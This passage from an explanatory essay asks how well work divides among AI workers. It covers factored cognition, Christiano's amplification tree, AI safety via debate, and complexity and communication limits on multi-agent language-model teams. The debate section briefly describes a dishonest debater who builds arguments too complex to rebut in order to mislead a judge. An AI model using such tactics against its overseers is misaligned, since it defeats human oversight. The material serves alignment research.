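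Looking for bridges also misses some easy divisions. Suppose an agent looks up a glossary, uses it to translate 100 documents, and then puts the translations in one file. The graph has no bridges, because every link is part of a loop through the glossary and the final file. The job still divides almost perfectly, because the glossary is short and every worker can have a copy. Judging how well a task divides therefore requires knowing how much information each link carries, as well as how many links there are.

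*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measures how much language models lose on puzzles by having to coordinate. Averaged over eleven models, the loss was greatest when the task was to find paths through a space and smallest when the answer was a short assignment of values to named things. This is probably because a worker can send a complete short assignment in one message for the others to check, whereas a path has to join up wherever it crosses from one worker's area into another's.

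### Four jobs

The same test applies to larger pieces of work.

| Job | What must cross between the parts | When it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Translating many documents | a glossary and style rules | once, at the start |
| Reconciling a ledger | entries still unmatched, and the running balance | forward, at each handoff |
| Designing an aircraft | weights, loads, dimensions | back and forth, many times |
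| Writing a novel | almost any detail | back and forth, often unforeseen |

Translation is easy to divide when the documents are unrelated. A contract and its appendices are harder to divide because a term must have the same meaning in all of them, though a shared glossary solves most of this problem.

A ledger is easy to divide if few entries stay open for long. If a customer often pays six old invoices at once, workers who each take a range of dates in turn have to pass along a long list of open invoices. Splitting the ledger by customer keeps those invoices with one worker. The burden of handoffs in practice has to be measured, but how the ledger is split can make a large difference to it.

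The groups designing the parts of an aircraft need to share only a few numbers, but those numbers keep changing. A heavier engine needs a stronger wing, which adds weight, which calls for more thrust. Engineers give each group a budget for weight and space so that most groups can work alone for a while. These budgets can fail, as Ethiraj and Levinthal's account of Intel's Itanium chip shows. Up to 500 people worked on separate modules of the chip. When they first fitted the modules together, the chip was far too big to make economically, and the modules kept growing as the engineers refined them. A new manufacturing process solved that problem. Then small changes to speed up slow signals in one module upset the timing in others, and the rework spread to several hundred people.

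A novel is the hardest of the four to split by chapter. The author may decide in chapter 30 to make a remark from chapter 2 important, and a summary written after chapter 2 wouldn't include it. Each worker could receive the whole text so far, but a novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, and workers who all read nearly everything save little by dividing the job. An outline helps more with a formulaic thriller than with a book whose author discovers the plot while writing. It may work better to split the job by role, with one worker drafting and another criticising the complete draft.

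### Hard to divide, or badly divided

A team that fails may simply have divided the task in the wrong place. Thirty steps can be grouped in about 850,000 billion billion ways. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite work showing that finding the best grouping is NP-complete, which means that no known method is sure to solve large cases quickly. But in their simulation, a roughly correct division did as well as the true one. The greater difficulty is that people rarely have the table of links to begin with. The Itanium engineers found many of the links when their work broke something.

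AI coordinators have the same trouble, because the bridges in a run are only certain once the run is over, so a coordinator has to guess where they will be. On the everyday tasks, Yuan and colleagues' method scored 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision (the share of its cuts that were real) with recall (the share of real cuts that it found). Precision was more closely related to good results per token. A false cut can leave a worker waiting for information that never comes, which is another reason to keep work together when in doubt. Fixing the whole plan in advance also hurt on the everyday tasks, where a team of four scored 68.9 with a fixed plan and 71.8 when it divided the work as it went. On the research tasks, which resemble one another more, the two approaches scored about the same.

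The task in Ngo's essay could be one that can't be divided or one that nobody has yet found a way to divide. He wrote that he couldn't see how services would share the work, which shows only that he hadn't found a division. He also thought his objection was weaker against a scheme that splits questions through many layers, because people wouldn't need to understand the layers in the middle. One successful division is enough to show that a task can be divided, as with the expert who succeeded where six automated frameworks had failed. Showing that a task can't be divided takes more than repeated failures. It requires a proof that every way of splitting the task requires the parts to exchange a lot of information, and such proofs exist only for precisely stated problems.

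## What networks of small steps can compute

Other proofs show how to divide some problems far more finely than one would expect, into steps that each do almost no work and pass on almost no information. Some AI safety researchers hoped that difficult thinking in general might divide in a similar way. Ought, a non-profit research group, called this hypothesis *factored cognition* in 2018. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks, each of which they can solve in a manageable time. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, add that each subtask must be self-contained. Someone should be able to solve a piece of a hard physics problem without having seen the whole problem or even knowing that it is about physics. On most teams, by contrast, everyone knows what the project is.

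### A tree of short jobs

The best-known design for such a network comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. A person receives a question and a short time to answer it, say ten minutes. If the question is too hard to answer in that time, the person may put sub-questions to copies of themselves. Each copy also has ten minutes, may ask further copies, and returns only its answer. If every worker above the bottom level asks ten sub-questions and the tree has seven levels, it contains 1,111,111 workers, who together do about 93 years of full-time work.

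Christiano wanted a way to train powerful AI systems that stay close to human judgment. According to a comment on Goldhaber and Evans's post, developers can collect plenty of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but not in ten years. So they would train a model to imitate the ten-minute work, arrange many copies of it in a tree, train a new model to imitate the tree, and repeat. If a tree of short jobs can't match systems trained in other ways, people will have strong reasons to build those systems instead. Christiano's plan therefore depends on factored cognition working well, much as Drexler's depends on bounded services being good enough.

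### A million checks or twenty moves

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the question gets longer. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly once somebody supplies the evidence. For example, finding a school timetable without clashes may take a very long search, but checking a finished one is quick. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P.

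A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether a statement that alternates "for all" and "there exists" is true. Suppose there are 20 switches, each on or off, and a rule that accepts some complete settings and rejects others. The problem is to decide whether for every setting of switch 1 there is a setting of switch 2 such that for every setting of switch 3 there is a setting of switch 4, and so on up to switch 20, so that the rule accepts the result. The order matters because, if there were two switches and the rule required them to differ, every setting of switch 1 would have a setting of switch 2 that works, but no single setting of switch 2 would work for every setting of switch 1.

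A tree of workers can determine whether the statement is true. The worker at the top asks two copies of itself whether the rest of the statement holds, one with switch 1 on and one with it off. Each copy does the same for switch 2. After 20 levels, 2²⁰ (1,048,576) workers each check the rule against one combination of switch settings and pass their answers back up. A worker handling a "for all" switch answers yes only if both copies do, and a worker handling a "there exists" switch answers yes if at least one does. No worker reads more than the rule, 20 settings and two one-word answers.

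A debate can settle the same statement in 20 moves. One player argues that the statement is true and sets the "there exists" switches. The other argues that it is false and sets the "for all" switches. They move in order, and then a judge checks the rule once. Whichever player is right has a winning reply to everything the other does, so with perfect play, one check replaces a million. But a player may have to search much of the tree to find the perfect move, so the debate reduces the judge's work without reducing the players'.

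Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved the general result in *AI safety via debate*. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge whose verdict is correct if both players play perfectly. The judge's running time and the number of moves both grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without the players, such a judge could solve only problems in P, and with a single adviser supplying evidence, only problems in NP.

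One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 78,600 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the correct number, 41,538, her total implies 37,062 in the upper half, which is wrong. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree over whether one particular number is prime. The judge catches the error by adding, subtracting and testing whether that one number is prime.

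Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" and didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, but they hoped the results meant that human supervision need not limit what safe systems can do. In a small experiment, they had two agents compete to convince an image-recognition program that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This shows that a very narrow interface can be enough if an agent that has seen everything chooses what passes through it.

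Perfect play is a strong assumption. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the honest player in the original scheme might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed debates in which the honest player needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest player who uses exponentially many. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another difficulty, which Barnes and Christiano found in 2020. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one had no short rebuttal. Bob can always point to the half that contains the error in the prime-counting debate, but in an ordinary argument he may be sure that there is an error without knowing where it is.

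### How far a tree can reach

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worked out what Christiano's tree could solve if every worker could solve any problem in P and training always produced a perfect imitation. His first construction is the chain that turns an integrated agent into services, in which each worker passes the whole memory to a single copy. It reaches PSPACE because one worker must be able to read the whole memory, which limits the memory's length.

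A commenter then proposed a better division, in which no worker holds the memory, and Hubinger, who had been working on a similar proof, agreed. A worker gets a question such as "Which symbol is in cell 512 after step 900?" The answer depends only on what cells 511, 512 and 513 contained after step 899, so the worker asks three copies of itself about those cells. The questions stay short even when the computation is astronomically long, because a 30-digit number is enough to label any of its steps. Workers who ask only short questions can therefore solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The chain can't do this if EXP is larger than PSPACE, as most theorists believe. If the workers may also pass references to files of any size and open only the parts they need, the tree can solve every problem that a computer can solve.

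However, for a computation of 1,000 steps, a tree in which every worker asks three new questions makes about 10⁴⁷⁷ calls, which is far too many to run. Only about a million of the questions are different, so saving and reusing the answers would make the job manageable. But the system would then have to keep a million answers in storage outside the workers, and together those answers are a complete record of the computation.

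Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved something similar about language models. Their model has two extra commands. One pauses the current context and opens a fresh one for a subtask, and the other closes that context and returns only its answer. Paused contexts sit in ordinary storage, and the model reads only the active one. With a context of length *S*, this model can solve any problem whose running time grows at most exponentially with *S*. A model that works in one context and periodically summarises it can solve only problems that need no more than about *S* of memory, and Yang and colleagues proved that no other way of managing a single context does better. One level of subtasks only matches summarising, and the extra power comes from nesting subtasks many levels deep.

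The theorem has three practical limits. Each context must still hold whatever input the subtask has to read, so the method alone doesn't help find one fact in a very long document. The nesting may have to be exponentially deep, and the model may repeat the same calls many times unless something saves the answers. The theorem also favours services over agents less than it seems to, because the power depends on access to outside storage, which both designs can have. An integrated agent that can write files and read them back could store its own paused work there, and would then have the same power.

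### Five states are enough

The chain of services that copies an agent passes the agent's complete memory from one service to the next. Barrington's theorem, which David Barrington proved in the mid-1980s, shows that for a large class of problems each service needs to pass on almost no information.

Suppose a chain of workers must decide whether a majority of 1,001 voters said yes. Each worker can look at one vote and pass a message to the next. The obvious method is to keep a tally, which takes about ten bits. Viola and Zhou's lecture notes, *Barrington's Theorem* (2009), report that theorists had conjectured that no chain of reasonable length could do this with messages of fixed size. Barrington showed that a message with only five possible values is enough if later workers can look at the same votes again. *Barrington's Theorem* (2008), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow,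 points out that this is less than three bits.

The five messages are numbered 1 to 5. Shuffle A moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 back to 1. Shuffle B moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 back to 1. To check whether two statements are both true, the chain starts at 1 and goes through four stages. It applies A if the first statement is true, then applies B if the second is true, then undoes A if the first is true, and then undoes B if the second is true.

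| Which statements are true | After A | After B | After undoing A | After undoing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| only the first | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| only the second | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If either statement is false, the shuffles cancel and the chain returns to 1. If both are true, it ends at 3, because doing A and B and then undoing them in the same order doesn't bring the messages back to where they started. Together, the four stages again either change nothing or move all five messages round in one loop, so each "statement" can itself be the result of a smaller chain of the same kind. A final fixed shuffle turns "true" into "false", and any logical formula can be built from "and" and "not".

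Each layer of logic makes the chain at most four times as long, so Viola and Zhou state that a chain with five possible messages and 4ᵈ steps can compute any function computed by a circuit with *d* layers of two-input gates. The class NC¹ contains the functions, such as majority voting, for which *d* grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of inputs, so the length of their chains grows as a fixed power of that number. Fortnow also mentions a stronger result by Cai and Furst, which covers everything in PSPACE. Each worker there receives the original question, its own number in the sequence and no more than three bits from the previous worker, but the chain may be exponentially long.

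Keeping the message narrow can require many more steps. A circuit with ten layers can combine at most 1,024 inputs, and its chain may need 4¹⁰ steps, or about a million. Deciding a majority among 1,024 voters takes more than ten layers, so that chain is even longer, whereas one worker with a ten-bit tally could decide it by reading each vote once.

Barrington's chain is also fragile in a way that a tally isn't. Shuffles never send two different messages to the same place, so if one worker passes on a wrong message, the chain ends in the wrong place even if the others make no mistakes. If each of a million workers has a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake, the chance that nobody does is only about 37%. No worker could notice a mistake, because a message such as "4" has no meaning that they could check against the votes. People can't tell what the chain is doing from its record, even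 though every part is simple and every message is recorded, so dividing a system into parts doesn't always give the visibility Drexler hoped for.

Neither Fortnow nor Viola and Zhou apply Barrington's theorem to AI services, so any lesson for them is an inference. The theorem is most useful against claims that services can't do a task because too little information passes between them. A narrow interface isn't enough to support such a claim. But each worker in Barrington's chain can go back to any part of the input, which makes a large difference. When each worker holds only part of the input, there are proofs that a great deal of information must pass between them.

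The theorem can prove that a chain of small steps exists, but it doesn't help anyone design one. The chain is just the circuit rewritten, so somebody must already have the circuit. There is a known circuit for counting votes, but nobody has one for writing a good essay. Finding the steps was the main problem Ought and its collaborators ran into when they asked people to work in small steps.

### Ten minutes at a time

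From September to November 2018, Goldhaber and Evans, with help from Ought, ran a relay for 103 volunteer programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a shared code editor before someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over. One programmer alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

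The players started 40 problems and solved four in 48 total hours of work. They spent an average of about 72 minutes on each problem, so many of the unsolved problems had received less time than a slow solo programmer would need. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players, but they hadn't run a controlled comparison. Goldhaber later commented that the problems, the teams or the software might have caused the poor results, and that the experiment didn't show much about factored cognition in general.

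How the players used their ten minutes is more informative than the score. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the entire turn reading. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players began marking their notes to show what later players could skip, and some spent whole turns tidying up. The longest chain, in which 41 players worked for a total of nearly seven hours, failed partly because of one wrong line of code. Nobody found it in a ten-minute turn, because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program. The players had divided up the coding well enough, but nobody had the job of understanding the whole program.

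Ought next gave each worker a much smaller job and a fixed structure. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree, with supporting claims under the main one and short quotations under those. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely the claim was given the evidence they were shown. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

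The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgments. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each type of tree, it picked the scoring settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| What the judges saw | Overall accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
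| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| Single steps from a tree with supporting claims | 69% | 42% | 91% |

With the larger trees, the judges accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so the method clearly had some effect. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and accuracy depended heavily on them. Two other plausible settings gave 59% and 55% on the same trees, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The larger trees also didn't do reliably better than the smaller ones, which is disappointing because the method's promise depends on depth.

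Many true claims were rejected partly because every step had to pass. The larger trees had about four steps. If judges wrongly reject a sound step one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, a true claim with four steps is accepted only 41% of the time. Deeper trees would lead to even more rejections of true claims unless individual judgments became much more reliable, and Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same step.

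Other errors came from dividing up the task. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Ebert had called the activists "kids" and "brats", and quotations of those words seemed to support the claim. He meant immature adults, which was obvious from several remarks elsewhere in the 5,000-character review, but no single 200-character quotation could show this to the judge. True claims failed for a similar reason, since a paragraph can make it plain that Ebert liked a film without containing a sentence in which he says so.

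Ought thought that bigger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals in the judges' own sort of language, rather than only quotations, would help. It also listed serious weaknesses in the experiment: its employees had written both the claims and the trees, they had chosen claims that suited small trees, and some judges had seen several steps from one tree. I treat the accuracy figures as weak evidence either way. The errors are better evidence because, as in Ngo's complaint about essays, an overall impression mattered and the interface had no place for it.

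### Language models as workers

Language models remove some of the practical obstacles. They read ten pages in seconds, will work on a fragment of a task, and can run in thousands of copies, which makes much larger trees feasible. Ought later published software for factored cognition with language models.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system that also gets around the limit on input length. The long text is stored as a variable in a programming environment instead of in the model's context, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls. The system did well on problems with very long inputs and on general reasoning. The model can go back and open another part of the text, much as Barrington's workers can look again at any vote, whereas in Ought's experiment an expert chose which 200 characters a judge could see.

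Yang and colleagues tested whether a model can be trained to divide its own work. They trained an existing model to solve logic puzzles by trying a setting, opening a subtask for the rest of the puzzle, and backing up after a contradiction. They also trained a small model from scratch to evaluate positions in Go on a four-by-four board. On Go, the model that used nested contexts beat models that wrote out their reasoning in a single context, and it did better on searches longer than those in its training. Go suits nested contexts because each possible move leads to a separate position, which can be evaluated in a new context with little information about the earlier game beyond any positions that the rules forbid players to recreate.

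Debate has had some success too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges who couldn't read a short story answered questions about it more accurately after the debaters had trained against copies of themselves. Earlier experiments on the same stories had conflicting results, seemingly in part because they differed in their debates and in their judges' access to the story.

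In the Go experiment, the model learned from examples produced by an exact solver, so the researchers already had a method for the task. Researchers also supplied the strategy in a 2025 run in which language models completed more than a million steps of a puzzle, one small step at a time. The model in *Recursive Language Models* comes closer to what Christiano's tree requires because it decides for itself how to divide a text. Even there, a single model at the top reads the question, chooses the division and combines the answers.

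## What is provably lost when information is split

Barrington's chain needs only five possible messages because every worker can look at the votes again. In most organisations, and in many teams of language models, a worker sees part of the material and passes the others a summary. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about what is lost this way. Their most general result always favours the integrated agent, but it assumes that agent is ideal.

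### The reader who sees everything

Suppose an assistant reads a loan application and sends a one-page summary to a director, who decides from the summary. Someone who has read the whole file never has to do worse than the director, because they could write the same summary and decide from it as the director would. They can also use any useful information that the summary omits.

This is already nearly the proof. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X* all the material, and *Z* whatever reaches the final decision maker after any number of workers have passed it along. Then *Z* = *g*(*X*, *U*), where *U* stands for random choices by the workers that have nothing to do with *Y*. If the director follows a rule φ, the decision is φ(*g*(*X*, *U*)). Someone who sees *X* can make the random choices themselves, apply *g* and then φ, and get the same average loss. So every rule open to the director is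 also open to the person with the file, and the best choice from a larger set can't be worse:

min over ψ of E[loss(ψ(*X*), *Y*)] ≤ min over φ of E[loss(φ(*Z*), *Y*)].

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) proves the result in this form for any network without loops. The result is closely related to the data processing inequality of information theory, which states that *Z* can't contain more information about *Y* than *X* does.

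The theorem assumes unlimited attention. Liu and colleagues put "under unlimited context" in its title and treat it as a sanity check, because real readers have limits. A model with a 200,000-token context can take in at most 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each, however good it would be at using the rest. (Models also tend to get worse as their contexts fill up, well before they reach the limit.)

The theorem also assumes unlimited computation. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors, so a note listing them adds no information, yet anyone who needs the factors would much rather have the note than compute them. Much of what workers do for each other is write notes like this. The theorem holds the evidence fixed as well, so it doesn't cover a team whose members find evidence that the single agent never saw.

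For real systems, then, the theorem sets a ceiling on quality and leaves open which design gets closer to it.

### Equal budgets

Tran and Kiela proved much the same theorem and tested the prediction they drew from it. They gave multi-fact questions from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue to Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent could use its whole thinking budget in one call. In the sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps, workers took the steps in turn and passed messages forward, and a last call combined the results. In the debate team, two workers answered separately and criticised each other before a last call settled the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight pairings of model and question set.

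| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single agent leads from 500 tokens upward. Its lead over the sequential team settles at about four points, but the debate team is within one point by 5,000 tokens. The order reverses at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because no model reasons usefully on so small a budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, however, debate beat the ordinary single agent every time at the larger budgets, though prompting the single agent to think for longer closed much of the gap.

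The token budgets were caps that the models didn't always reach. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 300 tokens of visible reasoning on average when it worked alone and around 500 in the sequential team, so the team wrote more and still did worse. Of 1,175 answers, both designs were right on 265, only the single agent on 124, and only the team on 72. If the single agent had been the ideal reader that the theorem assumes, the team would never have been right where the single agent was wrong.

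Tran and Kiela also damaged the input text to imitate a reader who can't use all of it, testing only Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team did better. Deleting tokens caused no such reversal at the heaviest level, and the single agent led throughout when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Their explanation is that working in steps helps when a model has trouble telling good information from bad, and that length alone isn't the problem. That seems plausible, but it rests on one fairly small model.

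### When the message is the problem

Papers that cite *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) for the theorem about the reader who sees everything are relying on an early version. The version of 31 October 2026 leaves that theorem out of its main text and studies a different problem, described below. The early version also reported an experiment with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. Ao and colleagues then arranged copies of it in a relay, where the first copy analysed the question without answering it and each later copy saw only the message before it. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two copies and to 22.5% with five, below the 25% expected from guessing.

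A sensible team would not hide the question from the person who has to answer it, so these figures measure the effect of a very bad interface and are little evidence about teams in general. In another relay, the copies passed on the probability of each of the four options instead of prose. With three copies in both cases, passing probabilities scored 75.2% on 50 of the questions, and prose scored 58.1%.

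When there is too much material for one reader, some information has to go through a hierarchy or go unused. Liu and colleagues worked out when a hierarchy preserves it. For example, workers might vote on a yes-or-no question in groups of three, with each group passing its majority vote up to the next layer. If each worker is right 51% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 51.5% of the time, so a layer multiplies a small edge over chance by 1.5. Shared errors and garbled messages reduce the multiplier. If the three copy the same mistake or insight 20% of the time and 5% of votes arrive flipped, the multiplier is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 1.26, and the edge grows from layer to layer. With 40% shared votes and 15% flipped, it is 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 1.5) = 0.91, and the edge shrinks toward zero as layers are added. The simulations that support this use the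 same assumptions as the theory, so the threshold, a multiplier of 1, is still a prediction about real models.

### Facts and opinions

Three people each toss a fair coin and hide the result. They want to know whether the number of heads is odd, which computer scientists call the exclusive or (XOR) of three bits. Seeing two of the coins is no more help than seeing none, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. But if each person announces their result, which takes one bit, they all know the answer. One bit each is still enough if everyone has a million coins, since each person only has to say whether their own number of heads is odd.

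Exchanging opinions would not help them. If asked how likely the total is to be odd, all three would honestly answer 50%, and no method of voting or averaging could get any information out of those answers.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested language models on a similar problem with two parties. One agent knew what a customer had ordered, and the other knew the product's specifications, including its connector type. If there are two equally likely types, each agent's estimate that the product matches the order is 50%, whatever it has seen. When the agents reported probabilities and a formula combined them, three models each got 44 of 60 cases right. When a fixed rule passed on the specifications themselves, the score was 60 out of 60. Reporting probabilities was good enough in another task, where three sensors gave independent readings of one machine.

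Chu and Shen could also calculate in advance how much information a set of probability reports would lose. In nine versions of a task with noisy sensors, the measured loss for their larger Qwen model was within 0.02 nats of the calculated loss (a bit is about 0.69 nats). The theory predicted this language-model team's loss quite precisely, though the tasks were artificial and the researchers knew every probability.

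### How much has to be sent

The XOR needs few bits because everybody knows beforehand what to compute. Suppose instead that one agent has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of 64 error codes, and a technician knows which code came up. If the agent with the manual has to send a single message without knowing the code, it must send 64 bits to guarantee that the technician gets the right answer. There are 2⁶⁴ possible manuals, and each needs a different message. If two manuals that differed in entry 17 produced the same message, a technician with code 17 would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. If the technician speaks first, six bits are enough to name the code and one is enough to answer.

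In Chu and Shen's version of this test, with manuals of 16 or 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens on delivered messages, both Qwen models got all 100 cases right when the technician asked first. They got 74 when the manual's holder had to send entries without knowing which one was needed. Asking first no longer had an advantage once the whole manual was written in a compact code that fitted the limit. Gemma, a smaller model, often left the error code out of its question, and then asking first didn't help. The proof counts only bits, and a model can receive enough of them and still fail to use them correctly. With a 1,024-entry manual, Qwen received every entry in compact form but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until the researchers let it think for longer.

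For some problems, asking questions can't reduce communication by much. Suppose two clerks each have a list of the invoices they have paid, out of *n* in all, and want to know whether any invoice is on both lists. Consider every case in which the second clerk paid exactly the invoices that the first did not. There are 2ⁿ of these, one for each possible first list, and the right answer is always "no overlap". If two of these cases, with different first lists *S* and *T*, led to word-for-word the same conversation, the clerks would also have that conversation when one had the list from the first case and the other had the list from the second. They would again answer "no overlap", but because *S* and *T* differ, at least one of these mixed pairs does overlap. Every case therefore needs its own conversation, and that takes at least *n* bits. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger (1992), in *The Probabilistic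 Communication Complexity of Set Intersection*, proved that the number of bits needed remains proportional to *n* even if the clerks may occasionally be wrong.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so a 300-token summary can carry about 5,000. With that interface, it is impossible to check without error for overlaps between two lists totaling 10,000 invoices. If the interface can carry a full list, the check is easy, because an ordinary program can compare the two lists in an instant.

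These results show a disadvantage for teams only when the information started out in one place and somebody split it. If the clerks work in different companies, an integrated agent also has to get both lists before it can compare them, which means moving about as many bits.

### One message too few

A problem called *pointer chasing* shows how much the number of exchanges can matter. Alice and Bob each have a list of *n* entries, and every entry gives a position in the other person's list. They start at the first entry in Alice's list, go to the position it gives in Bob's list, then to the position that entry gives in Alice's list, and so on for *k* steps. An investigator tracing a payment from a bank record to a contract to another bank account does something similar, because what they find at each step determines where they look next.

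If Alice and Bob can send *k* messages, they can take turns sending the next position. With a billion entries each and 100 steps, this takes 100 messages of 30 bits, or 3,000 bits in total. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is nearly the fewest bits possible, even if Alice and Bob can exchange any number of messages.

With one message fewer, the number of bits needed jumps. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, proved that with *k* − 1 messages the total must be at least on the order of *n*/*k* + *k* bits, which is about ten million in the example, give or take a constant factor. They also describe a simple method, due to Nisan and Wigderson, that gets within a modest factor of this bound. Alice and Bob first send each other 10*n*/*k* randomly chosen entries, a tenth of each list here,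 and then follow the pointers as before. When the path reaches an entry that both already know, they can skip a message. The chance of missing all the shared entries in 100 steps is about one in 38,000. The method uses many bits because Alice and Bob must send entries before they know which ones the path will reach, so most of what they send goes unused.

The penalty is large only when the path is short compared with the lists. Fischer and colleagues show that losing a message adds little to the penalty once *k* passes roughly the square root of *n*.

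Many teams of language models work in a single round, with each worker reporting to the coordinator once. This works well for translation but would work very badly for tracing payments. Letting the workers ask one another questions fixes the problem, and a combination of narrow services can do that without becoming an integrated agent.

An integrated agent's information is also split once a job outgrows its context, and the agent has the same difficulty if it can't open entries in its notes directly. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's context and its stored files as two separate places. If the agent can open any entry directly, it follows *k* pointers in *k* reads. If it has to scroll through the file, and reads only entries that a pointer has led it to, it scrolls an average of at least 3*kn*/256 entries, which is over a billion in Alice and Bob's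 example. The paper also proves more generally that known lower bounds on traffic between a computer's fast and slow memory apply to traffic between an agent's context and its files.

### Two controllers

Planning becomes harder when the parts must not only answer a question but also act, each on its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) analyses this using a standard model of acting under uncertainty, in which each action brings a reward and changes the state of the world, partly by chance. When a single controller sees only part of the state and has a limited number of steps, finding its best policy is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The paper proves that with two controllers that have separate observations and a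 shared reward, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which checking the evidence may take exponential time. No fast general method can exist for NEXP-complete problems, whereas for PSPACE-complete problems this is almost universally believed but not proved.

A small example shows why splitting information makes planning harder. Suppose a controller sees one yes-or-no signal before each of ten actions. Its policy must choose an action for each of the 2,046 possible signal histories. A single controller can make these choices one at a time, because the signals it has seen are enough to work out the best action from then on. With two controllers, the best action for each depends on what the other is about to do, which depends on signals that only the other has seen. Each must allow for everything the other might have seen, so neither policy can be worked out one history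 at a time.

The theorem is about the worst-case difficulty of finding the best pair of policies. It doesn't mean that two controllers must perform badly, and a decent pair of policies may be easy to write down. In terms of the four senses, this is a result about design. It also assumes that the controllers can't communicate freely. If they can share everything they see instantly and without penalty, they amount to a single controller, and the problem is back in PSPACE. If messages carry a penalty, planners have to decide when a message is worth sending, and the problem is in general as hard as before.

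*A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) gave a small example of the same problem decades earlier. A number is drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees the number exactly and may shift it. The second sees the shifted number with random noise of standard deviation 1 added, and must guess the shifted number. Together they try to minimize, on average, 0.04 times the square of the shift plus the square of the guessing error. Control theorists knew that when a single controller remembers everything, the best rule for this type of problem is a straight-line formula. Witsenhausen showed that the best rules for these two controllers are not straight-line formulas.

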